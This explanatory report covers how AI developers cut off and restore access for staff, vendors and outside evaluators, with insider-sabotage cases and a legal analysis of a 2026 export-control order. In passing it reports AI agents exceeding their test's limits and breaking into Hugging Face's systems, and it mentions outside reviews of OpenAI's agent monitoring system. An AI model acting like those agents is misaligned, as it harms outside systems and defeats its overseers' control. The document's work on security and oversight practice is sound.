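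Besides network access, Muneeb had kept his company laptop and a government identity card. At 6:22 p.m., according to the indictment, he began copying 1,805 files from the laptop to a USB drive, which he could have done without a network connection. Three days later, someone wiped both brothers' laptops by reinstalling their operating systems. Remote locking might have prevented the copying, and collecting the laptops that evening would have preserved the evidence. Muneeb also drove to Texas with the identity card, the kind of property that PS-4 requires an organisation to collect.

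Some of the data was never recovered. Claims Journal reports that agencies lost public-records requests filed over four days beginning on 14 February, which suggests that the latest usable backup was four days old. A new backup before the meeting could have saved those requests.

Opexus told CyberScoop that it had not handled the terminations appropriately and had retrained its HR staff (*Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*). This training is sensible, but HR can't see who is still connected to a server, so security has to confirm that access is cut off before the termination meeting continues.

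Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. He has since tried to withdraw the plea, as Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*. A jury convicted Sohaib in May of conspiracy, password trafficking and illegally possessing firearms, according to the US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virginia Man*.

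The US Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco’s Network* reports that Sudhish Ramesh resigned from Cisco in about April 2018 and, that September, ran code from his own Google cloud account that deleted 456 of the company's virtual machines. The deletion shut down more than 16,000 WebEx Teams accounts for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded customers more than $1 million.

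Ramesh used his key to Cisco's servers at Amazon Web Services, according to ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack*. Nobody has explained publicly why the key still worked, but most likely it was never cancelled. Disabling his directory account and collecting his laptop would not have stopped a program running in another company's cloud from using a valid key.

NCS, a technology services company in Singapore, had more opportunities to notice that a former employee still had access. The company dismissed Kandula Nagaraju for poor performance in October 2022, and his last day was 16 November. CNA's *Fired employee accessed company's computer test system and deleted servers* (2024), which cites court documents, reports that he logged in with administrator credentials six times in January 2023, once in February and 13 times in March. During some of these sessions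 he tested deletion scripts. On 18 and 19 March he ran a script that deleted the test system's servers one by one, and NCS discovered the damage the next day. A court sentenced him to two years and eight months in prison.

An alert on Nagaraju's first visit would have given NCS ten weeks to act. According to Morales in *Disgruntled ex-employee costs company over $600,000*, the company blamed "human oversight" in administering a standalone test environment. Standalone systems are easy to forget because someone disabled in the central directory may still have access to them. An AI developer's evaluation sandboxes can have the same weakness, particularly if engineers isolated them on purpose. If Nagaraju's 20-person team shared the administrator login, NCS also needed to change the password as soon as he left the team.

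The length of the delay in revoking access is a poor guide to the damage. Muneeb Akhter needed an hour, while Ramesh and Nagaraju had months and each did the reported damage within a day or two. A faster deadline would have stopped those two only if it had covered the credentials their employers overlooked, so the employers needed a complete list of credentials more than they needed speed.

### Why transfers fail quietly

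NIST's control for internal moves, *PS-5 Personnel Transfer*, requires an organisation to review whether the person still needs their current access, start any transfer actions within a set time, change permissions to match the new job and notify the relevant staff. FedRAMP sets a 24-hour limit for starting the transfer actions and for notifying staff, according to Cloudaware's *PS-5 Personnel Transfer*.

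But the deadline applies to starting the actions, so opening a ticket on time could satisfy it even if the old permissions remain for months. PS-4, by contrast, sets a deadline for disabling access.

When someone leaves, visible tasks such as issuing a final payslip and collecting a laptop are reminders to revoke their access. A transfer lacks these reminders because the person still comes to work with a valid badge. They quickly complain if they lack a permission they need, but nobody complains about one they no longer need because it causes no immediate problem.

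It is also easier for everyone to leave the review to someone else. Tarleton State University's *PS-5* assigns it to the owner of the information, the former manager "and/or" the new manager, so each can assume that another has done it. TAMU-CC's *PS-5 Personnel Transfer* divides the work more clearly, with the hiring manager requesting new rights and the former manager ending unneeded ones. Even so, the former manager has little reason to hurry, because their team may still want the person's help and any later harm will probably look like the new team's problem.

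If every employee has 10 basic permissions and each team adds 30, someone who has worked in four teams and kept all their access has 130 permissions but needs only 40. Some combinations of permissions are riskier than their number suggests. A researcher who moves from evaluation to training and keeps both sets of access could read hidden test questions, train a model on them and then edit the grader, a combination that neither job alone would allow.

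When that person eventually leaves, a checklist built from their current role will miss whatever they kept from the previous three.

The best remedy is to treat a transfer as a departure followed by a hire. In the older guidance that Open Security Architecture's *PS-05 Personnel Transfer* reproduces, NIST listed closing old accounts and opening new ones among the steps a transfer may require. An AI company can get much the same result without changing anyone's email address:

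1. Before the move, the new manager lists what the job requires, and the old manager lists any unfinished work.
2. On the day, security removes every permission tied to the old role and grants the new ones.
3. If the old team still needs help, the old manager requests temporary access that expires after, say, two weeks.
4. The next day, someone tests whether the old permissions still work.

With this method, forgetting to grant a permission inconveniences the employee, who will report it. The usual approach is to keep every permission until someone objects, so forgetting to remove one leaves a security hole that nobody has a reason to report.

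### Restoring access after a suspension

If an investigation clears an engineer, the company should restore their access using the list of permissions it saved at the cut-off, removing any that would have expired anyway and adding any that the engineer's team gained in the meantime. Access to weights still needs two approvals.

Security should issue new passwords, keys and certificates instead of reactivating the old ones, because investigators may have handled the old ones and forgotten scripts may still contain them. Paused jobs and agents need a fresh check before they restart, because an agent following ten-day-old instructions might undo a repair a colleague has made since.

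Somebody should then test the restored access with the engineer, using a list of their normal tasks. At the same 1% error rate across 40 systems, one returning person in three will find something missing and may have to explain to a colleague, perhaps several times, why they have lost access to a tool they used last month. One named contact in security who can fix these problems would spare them most of those explanations.

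Even a complete restoration leaves marks elsewhere.

| What remains | How it can cause trouble | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A raised risk score | Other systems demand extra checks or refuse access | Send each system a correction |
| A gap in normal activity | Catching up on ten days' work looks like a mass download | Warn the analysts and adjust the baseline |
| An old security alert | A later investigator reads it as a history of suspicion | Record the finding beside the alert |
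| Lapsed training or approvals | The engineer loses access again without warning | Extend them by the length of the suspension |
| A note in the HR file | A manager sees it when considering a promotion | Attach the outcome and limit who can read it |

The risk score may be the hardest to correct, because the company may have sent it to outside vendors whose products keep their own copies. The company can correct the score if it has a list of every system that received the original warning.

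Deleting the whole record could hurt the engineer, because colleagues would still remember the absence and the engineer would have no proof that the company had cleared them. The company should keep the finding, give the engineer a copy, and restrict the underlying evidence to the few people who need it. It should also set a date for deleting that evidence, unless the law requires keeping it.

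## Contractors, vendors and outside evaluators

When a worker is dismissed, their employer's HR department knows first. For an AI developer's own engineers, that is the developer's HR department, but the developer may never find out that a data-labelling vendor has dismissed a worker who uses its models.

### Why vendor access outlasts the job

A developer can create a separate account for each of a vendor's workers, or it can give the vendor one key and let the vendor decide who uses it. A single key is less work for both companies, but the developer can't cut off one worker without cutting off all of them, and it can't tell from the logs which worker used the key.

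Subcontractors lengthen the delay in revoking access. Suppose a labelling vendor hires some workers through a staffing agency. The agency reports departures to the vendor once a week, the vendor has three days to tell the developer, and the developer takes a day to close the account. A worker who leaves just after the weekly report could keep access for 11 days, even though all three companies met their deadlines.

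The developer can revoke a vendor worker's access faster by linking its login service to the vendor's, so that disabling the worker in the vendor's directory also blocks new logins to the developer's systems. But the link could also let a vendor administrator give access to people the developer hasn't approved by adding them to the directory. The developer should therefore approve each new worker itself but accept removals from the vendor automatically.

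A lab can also make every vendor account expire each Friday unless a supervisor confirms by name that the worker is still on the project. If the supervisor forgets, an honest worker will complain on Monday and somebody will restore the account.

NIST covers these workers in a control called *PS-7 External Personnel Security*. An organisation must document its security requirements for outside staff, make providers follow them and monitor whether they do. Providers must also notify the organisation when someone with its credentials, badges or system privileges leaves or transfers. As with PS-4, NIST lets the organisation choose the deadline.

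PS-7 works only if the provider knows who has access. If a worker lends a login to a colleague, nobody will report the colleague's departure. The contract should therefore ban shared logins, require the vendor to name its subcontractors, and impose the same notice duty on each of them.

Developers also need prompt notice of incidents. OpenAI (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, began a cyber evaluation on 25 July and found on 28 July that models had gone beyond the test's limits. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August. If another tester had been running the same model with a similar set-up, OpenAI would have had no reason to intervene during those six days. OpenAI has said it will review how its testing partners handle credentials, when they must stop a test and how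 they report incidents.

### What the contract should settle

Many service contracts let a customer withdraw with 30 days' notice. That works for billing, but it would be dangerous if the vendor's staff kept access to an unguarded model during the notice period. The developer needs a separate right to suspend access for any worker, or for the whole vendor, immediately and without first proving a breach. Otherwise the suspension could itself breach the contract, because the vendor can't deliver work without access.

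A suspension clause should also cover how a suspension affects the vendor and the worker. The vendor shouldn't owe penalties for deadlines it misses because the developer locked it out. A labeller paid by the task earns nothing while suspended, and the vendor may drop someone an important client has flagged. The developer can reduce these harms by describing the suspension as a precaution, paying for lost hours during a short check and telling the vendor in writing if it clears the worker.

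If the developer decides to end the contract, it should close the accounts before sending the notice, just as Opexus should have disabled both twins' accounts before dismissing them. Confidentiality duties should continue after the contract ends.

The vendor will still hold the developer's material, such as prompts, model outputs, labelling instructions and perhaps test questions. Contracts usually require the vendor to return or destroy this material, but it is difficult to prove that it has been destroyed.

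| Evidence of deletion | What it supports | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Signed certificate | A named person accepts responsibility | Copies that person didn't know about |
| Wipe record for a device | That device no longer holds the data | Other devices |
| Destruction of the encryption key | Encrypted copies are unreadable | Decrypted copies, or a copy of the key |
| Search by an outside auditor | The auditor found nothing in the systems searched | Personal accounts and forgotten backups |

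Key destruction is the strongest of these if the developer holds the only key, because it works even if the vendor lies about keeping encrypted copies. A certificate is still useful, particularly if it lists each device, the method used and the person who checked it, as the sample form in NIST's guidelines on media sanitisation does.

A deletion certificate issued early is often untrue because copies remain in backups. A vendor that keeps backups for 90 days can't truthfully certify on day 10 that it has deleted everything. It should certify deletion from live systems first, and from backups once they expire. If the developer suspects wrongdoing, it should preserve evidence before asking anyone to delete anything.

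### Mistral's leaked weights

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model with about 70 billion parameters on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. It was an old Mistral model in compressed form, which Mensch said the company had distributed "quite openly".

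Mistral could have cancelled the customer's account, but that would have done little, because the customer already had the file and anyone who had downloaded it from Hugging Face could keep it. At five bits per parameter, a model of this size takes up about 44 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit connection can send in six minutes. Mensch suggested on the model's page that the uploader consider giving credit, and didn't publicly demand its removal.

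Mistral had put a watermark, a hidden identifying mark, in the model. A watermark can help a developer trace a leak and may deter a customer's staff from leaking the model, but it can't get a leaked model back. Mistral lost little because the model was old. A developer that wants to be able to withdraw a valuable model from customers should offer it through an interface or on machines it controls.

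### Mythos Preview and the Discord group

Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Mythos Preview behind an interface, but unauthorised users still gained access to the model. In April 2026 the company offered it to a small group of organisations to find flaws in their own software. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the offer and had been using the model regularly.

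The group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model used the login of a member who worked as an Anthropic contractor and information from a data leak at the start-up Mercor, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026) also reports the contractor's role and adds that the group guessed the model's online location. Bloomberg's source said the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models too, but had used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites.

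Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating access through a vendor's environment and had found no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. VKTR reported at the time that the company hadn't confirmed whether it had revoked the access. The data-labelling case described earlier, which Anthropic contained within 90 minutes of a tip, also involved contractors and Mythos Preview, so it is probably the same episode.

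Closing the route, an option Mistral no longer had, ended the group's use of the model. Anthropic couldn't take back the answers the group had saved or what its members had learned about unreleased models. The contractor's permission may have been valid, in which case checking whether the contractor still worked for the vendor wouldn't have exposed the problem. Anthropic needed to notice that several people were using one login. Accepting vendor logins only from approved devices would have made sharing harder.

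### Evaluators and the companies they judge

With outside evaluators, the worry is that a developer will revoke access too readily. A developer can usually cut off an evaluator who works in its offices and on its laptops more easily than it can cut off a vendor's worker. Because evaluators are there to find fault with the developer, it may also be tempted to cut them off for doing their job well.

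Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, as CNA reports.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

The six METR staff with access to Anthropic's systems are in the third tier. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question these without revealing what Anthropic removed. According to a CNA story, the permitted redactions cover areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

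SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Starting small with a new evaluator is reasonable, but it means the company SecureBio is reviewing decides whether SecureBio gets more.

Public accounts of the METR arrangement describe no limits on Anthropic's power to end it, such as a notice period, a list of permitted grounds or an appeal, although the agreement itself may contain them. METR's right to publish gives it some protection, because Anthropic would attract attention by expelling an evaluator that could then publish its findings. That protection depends on whether METR keeps the right after its access ends, which the public accounts don't address.

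These rights were recent and had been difficult to secure. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately characterise all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

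The companies' worry about trade secrets is serious, since an evaluator could carry research ideas to a rival. Negotiators have discussed having a developer's staff observe the evaluators, and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second rule would protect secrets but leave an evaluator more dependent on a single company.

### OpenAI's pilot and its November agreements

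METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested a more restrictive arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

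Access was very easy to withdraw because the evaluators took no devices or accounts home. The publication terms were weaker. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. If it did, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, the AI research labs Transluce and Goodfire, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

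| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Two | Six |
| Length | Not given in press reports | Three weeks | Four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Code, documents and some staff | Selected models, records and staff |
| Publication | No approval, narrow redactions | Broad summary, with redactions | Two reports, with redactions |
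| Can evaluators discuss redactions? | Yes | Not independently | Yes |

Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. But if OpenAI also ended Apollo's access, Apollo might be unable to gather independent evidence, and an important finding could go unpublished.

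OpenAI can also restrict an evaluator in subtler ways. In many cases it approves each member of the evaluator's team and can choose which employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who fears retaliation might reasonably stay silent. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack.

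Critics, including three recently dismissed OpenAI safety researchers, say these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Judging by the published terms, they are right. OpenAI replies that nobody has set standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It is also offering substantial access, including model checkpoints, source code and training data where an evaluation needs them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

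Even a brief suspension can take up much of a short engagement. A one-week suspension would have used up about a third of the three-week pilot, and a two-week suspension would use up a third of Transluce's six-week first assessment. A company can also let an agreement expire and decline to renew it, without giving a reason or formally revoking access.

Evaluators already consider how their reports could affect future access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, METR and Redwood investigated over six days and three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions. This first-hand account is better evidence of pressure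 than speculation about motives.

An evaluator that loses a developer's goodwill can lose access it uses for other work, not just for a single project. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

### Safeguards on both sides

Developers are more likely to grant deep access if they can trust the evaluator's security. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the risks into seven categories, including model theft, stolen credentials, accidental exposure and "access persistence", meaning access that lasts longer than it should. Their study for RUSI, a British defence think tank, drew on 39 experts and assigns each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both. Both need to act on access persistence,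 because the developer can close its own accounts but can't see every copy on the evaluator's systems.

All seven categories concern possible harm from giving access, so none covers a developer cutting off an evaluator too early. Hurel and colleagues do recognise that restricted access leaves evaluators without the information they need. Google supported the study, but the list would probably look similar without its money, because the workshops were about security. A developer that adopted the framework would still need to protect evaluators' independence separately.

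*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests some practical measures from other industries: temporary accounts that are disabled automatically, permissions limited to the evaluator's task, and records of which files someone opened. It also recommends confidentiality agreements and rules of engagement, as well as on-site reading rooms and escorts where evaluators need physical access.

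However, an account that expires automatically can cut off an evaluation before it is finished. Charnock and colleagues point out that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that other researchers need continued access to the same model version to repeat a test. The developer should therefore make the expiry date easy to extend and should preserve the version tested. A second evaluator could then check a disputed result through a new account.

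METR has published an unusually specific account of its own security. The policy, current as of February 2026, sets six levels of confidentiality. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can generate or see its outputs. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, even in conversations where everyone knows which model it is. Most of METR's services accept logins only from approved devices. Periodic access reviews catch permissions that the normal process for removing people has missed.

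This would prevent many of the mistakes that vendors make, although METR's automated system escalates an alert only after it has gone unresolved for 12 hours. A developer could reasonably ask METR to escalate after one hour when the alert concerns an unreleased model. METR's policy doesn't cover what happens to a developer's data after an evaluation, so the developer's contract with METR should cover it.

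METR has also shown how an outsider can check redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it the full report, and METR assessed the company's decisions about what to remove. Readers could then rely on a reviewer who had seen the missing passages. A developer that suspends someone's access could similarly show its evidence to a trusted outsider without publishing it.

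In exchange for good security, an evaluator should ask for four terms in its contract:

- The developer may suspend an individual at once, but must give the evaluator's organisation a written reason within a few days.
- The organisation may disclose that a suspension happened.
- The developer adds the lost time to the end of the engagement, or admits a replacement.
- The right to publish existing findings survives suspension and termination.

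None of these would stop a developer from revoking a thief's access. A developer might object that disclosing even the fact of a suspension could alert someone under investigation. Delaying disclosure by a few weeks would address that objection in most cases.

### Safe harbour for independent researchers

Many researchers test models through ordinary customer accounts, without any agreement with the developer. Their work can look like abuse, because checking whether a model will help build a weapon means asking it to. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* describes a March 2024 open letter in which more than 200 people asked developers to protect this research. They argued that fear of account bans and lawsuits was discouraging useful tests.

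*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, set out the accompanying proposal for a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from lawsuits if researchers followed established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. To protect researchers' accounts under the technical safe harbour, developers could let trusted outsiders, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, or offer an appeal with independent review when they suspended someone.

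Security teams have good reason to worry that an attacker could pose as a researcher or steal a real researcher's account, and that a detailed explanation of a suspension could teach an attacker how to avoid the next one. Reviewing these cases before suspension would be too slow, but reviewing them afterwards avoids most of the problem because the account stays closed while an independent reviewer examines the evidence confidentially.

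Vetting researchers in advance also keeps the number of appeals manageable. Suppose a developer suspends 10,000 accounts a month and 20 of them belong to genuine researchers. An appeal process open to everyone could attract thousands of false claims, but one limited to vetted researchers would produce about 20 cases. However, vetting favours people at well-known institutions, and some of the best jailbreaks come from hobbyists.

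Governments and companies have adopted only parts of the idea. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research of this kind, reasoning that the main obstacles came from companies' control over their own platforms. The EU published a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for their findings, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not disrupting the service. The code doesn't provide for independent review of a suspension, so the company still makes the initial decision about whether the evaluator broke those conditions.

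No leading developer appears to have publicly accepted independent review of its suspensions. In September 2026, evaluators again asked for protection from retaliation, in another open letter with more than 200 signatures. Reuters notes that the White House accord AI executives signed that month calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

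## Due process when a government orders or backs the revocation

In the June 2026 order described earlier, the US Commerce Department, rather than Anthropic, decided whose access would end. When a government orders a suspension, the US Constitution may entitle the suspended person to notice, reasons and a chance to reply, depending on what the government did and what the person lost.

### The June 2026 order

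The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any "foreign person" receive Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. US export law uses that term for anyone who is not a citizen, permanent resident, refugee or asylee, so the letter covered an engineer in San Francisco on a work visa as well as a customer in Singapore. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

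| Date in 2026 (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government phones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the letter |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress ask Lutnick for his evidence and criteria |
| 23 June | A customer with staff in Canada sues |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets Anthropic's foreign employees and some approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
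| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the remaining controls |

An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) described the 90-minute deadline. It expired at 2:30 p.m., before Anthropic had a written order. The letter arrived almost three hours later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

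Anthropic had some warning. Axios reports that officials spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5, after Amazon told them about a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws, though it had only verbal evidence to respond to. Its foreign employees had no chance to respond, and nothing they said about their own conduct could have helped them, because the government's complaint was about the model.

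Anthropic's foreign employees regained permission to use Mythos 5 before Fable 5. The letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for them but left Fable 5 restricted. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) dates the end of all the controls to 30 June. The restrictions on these employees therefore lasted 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5.

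### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require one to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks.

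The letter relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for the rule, because the rule also covered people with no evident link to those services, such as a Canadian working in California.

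A more basic problem is that it isn't clear that using a model counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who sends a prompt and gets text back never sees the model's weights or source code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department took the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

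Giving an employee access to the weights probably does release the technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), law professor Rozenshtein observes that a control on weights alone would barely affect ordinary users, who never receive them. It would instead affect employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, possibly including the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A future order could therefore be narrower than June's, easier to defend in court and much worse for foreign staff.

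Such an order would also be easier to carry out. Anthropic shut off everyone's access in June because it couldn't sort its customers by nationality at short notice. It has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect nationality data, according to Mondaq. Employers already have some of this information about their own staff, since a company sponsoring an H-1B work visa has to certify whether it needs an export licence for that worker.

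### What a court can review

People who want to challenge a federal agency usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court overturn decisions that are arbitrary or that ignore required procedures. But a section of the Export Control Reform Act, U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts export-control functions from the APA's rules on public notice, hearings and judicial review, with two exceptions. One covers civil penalties, which require notice and a hearing. A company that obeys an order therefore lacks the hearing rights it would have if it defied the order and faced a fine.

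Courts can probably still hear constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a covert technician at the CIA had told the agency that he was gay, and its director dismissed him under a law that allowed dismissals whenever the director thought them advisable in the national interest. The Supreme Court held that he couldn't challenge the dismissal under the APA, because the law gave judges no standard to apply. But he could bring constitutional claims, because Congress must be very clear if it wants to bar them. The export statute excludes certain sections of the APA but doesn't mention the Constitution, so an engineer could make the same argument.

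A court can also consider whether the department exceeded its statutory powers, but such claims are hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to order a textile company's removal from an export blacklist while its lawsuit continued, because the company was unlikely to show that the department had violated a clear command in the statute.

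The June order would have been a good test of these limits. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, argued among other things that the department lacked authority for the order. Anthropic negotiated instead, and the department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. DW reports that Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for security problems. *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) objects that a settlement made through private letters left no published standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government.

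The members of Congress who wrote on 18 June, two from each party, had asked for that. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether the department had first shown Anthropic the facts and given it a chance to fix the problem, but they didn't ask about notice to the employees.

### When the Constitution applies

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. Neither restricts a private company acting on its own, though its contracts and employment law may. To bring a due process claim, a suspended engineer must therefore first show that the government was responsible for the suspension.

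The Supreme Court's usual test comes from *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), in which nursing-home patients challenged decisions to move them to cheaper care. The Court held that a state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the law should treat the choice as the state's. The patients lost because the nursing homes had used their own medical judgement. The table applies that test to an AI company.

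| What the government does | Is it probably responsible for the suspension? |
|---|---|
| Orders the company to cut off a named engineer | Yes |
| Bars a whole nationality from a model | Yes |
| Threatens penalties unless the company acts | Probably |
| Shares a warning and leaves the decision to the company | Probably not |
| Checks an employee's background at the company's request | Probably not, if the company decides what to do |
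| Buys the company's models | No |

An engineer cut off by a government order would usually sue the government rather than the employer, which had little choice.

The engineer also has to show that they lost something the Constitution protects. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a job counts as property only if the holder has a legitimate claim to keep it, such as a contract that allows dismissal only for good reason. Most American AI researchers work at will, so they probably have no property in their jobs, let alone in a permission to read weights. Their better argument is about liberty and comes from a case about another engineer at a private company.

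William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and the general manager of a company that made equipment for the armed forces. In 1953 the Navy revoked his security clearance over alleged associations with communists and asked the company to keep him away from classified work. The company let him go, and he couldn't find another job in aeronautics. He could attend hearings, but the government relied on statements from informants he never saw and couldn't question.

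In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for Greene because neither Congress nor the president had authorised a procedure that could end someone's career without letting them confront their accusers. The Court didn't decide whether the Constitution would allow such a procedure. But it recognised that the liberty and property protected by the Fifth Amendment include the freedom to follow a chosen profession without unreasonable government interference.

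Two years later the Court reached the opposite result in *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961). Rachel Brawner was a cook at a cafeteria that a private firm ran on a naval weapons site in Washington. The site's security officer took away her badge, saying she didn't meet the security requirements, and the Navy refused her a hearing. The Court held, five to four, that she had no right to one, because the Navy was managing its own property and she had lost only the chance to work at that site. Her employer had offered her a job at another restaurant.

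If the government bars an AI engineer from one company's cluster and tells no one else, the engineer's loss is closer to Brawner's. If the bar would apply at every frontier developer, the loss is much closer to Greene's, because only a handful of companies do that work. In either case, the government would lack its strongest argument against Brawner, which depended on her workplace being a naval base rather than a private company's property.

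Under what lawyers call the "stigma-plus" test, damage to someone's reputation can also trigger due process protection, but usually only if they lose a legal right or status as well. A secret order that names an engineer as a security risk might meet this test if other people learned of it and it also made the engineer ineligible for certain work. An order that applies to every foreign person does not identify any one of them as a risk, so the employees who lost access in June have a weak stigma argument.

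None of these protections depends on citizenship, because the Fifth Amendment protects any "person" in the United States. An engineer on a visa in San Francisco can rely on it, but a foreign colleague in the London office almost certainly can't.

### Weighing one engineer's suspension

If the Constitution applies, a court has to decide how much process is due and when. It normally uses the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which a man lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. A court weighs three factors:

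1. the importance of what the person stands to lose
2. the risk of a mistake under the current procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

Suppose the government receives a tip that an engineer plans to copy a model's weights for a foreign company, and it orders the developer to suspend the engineer's access. An indefinite suspension would be a much more serious loss than a week off on full pay, particularly for someone on an H-1B visa, who has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. The tip might be old or concern someone with a similar name, and a short written summary of it would let the engineer point that out. The government has a very strong interest in acting before the engineer can copy the weights, but a much weaker interest in still withholding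 its reasons a month later.

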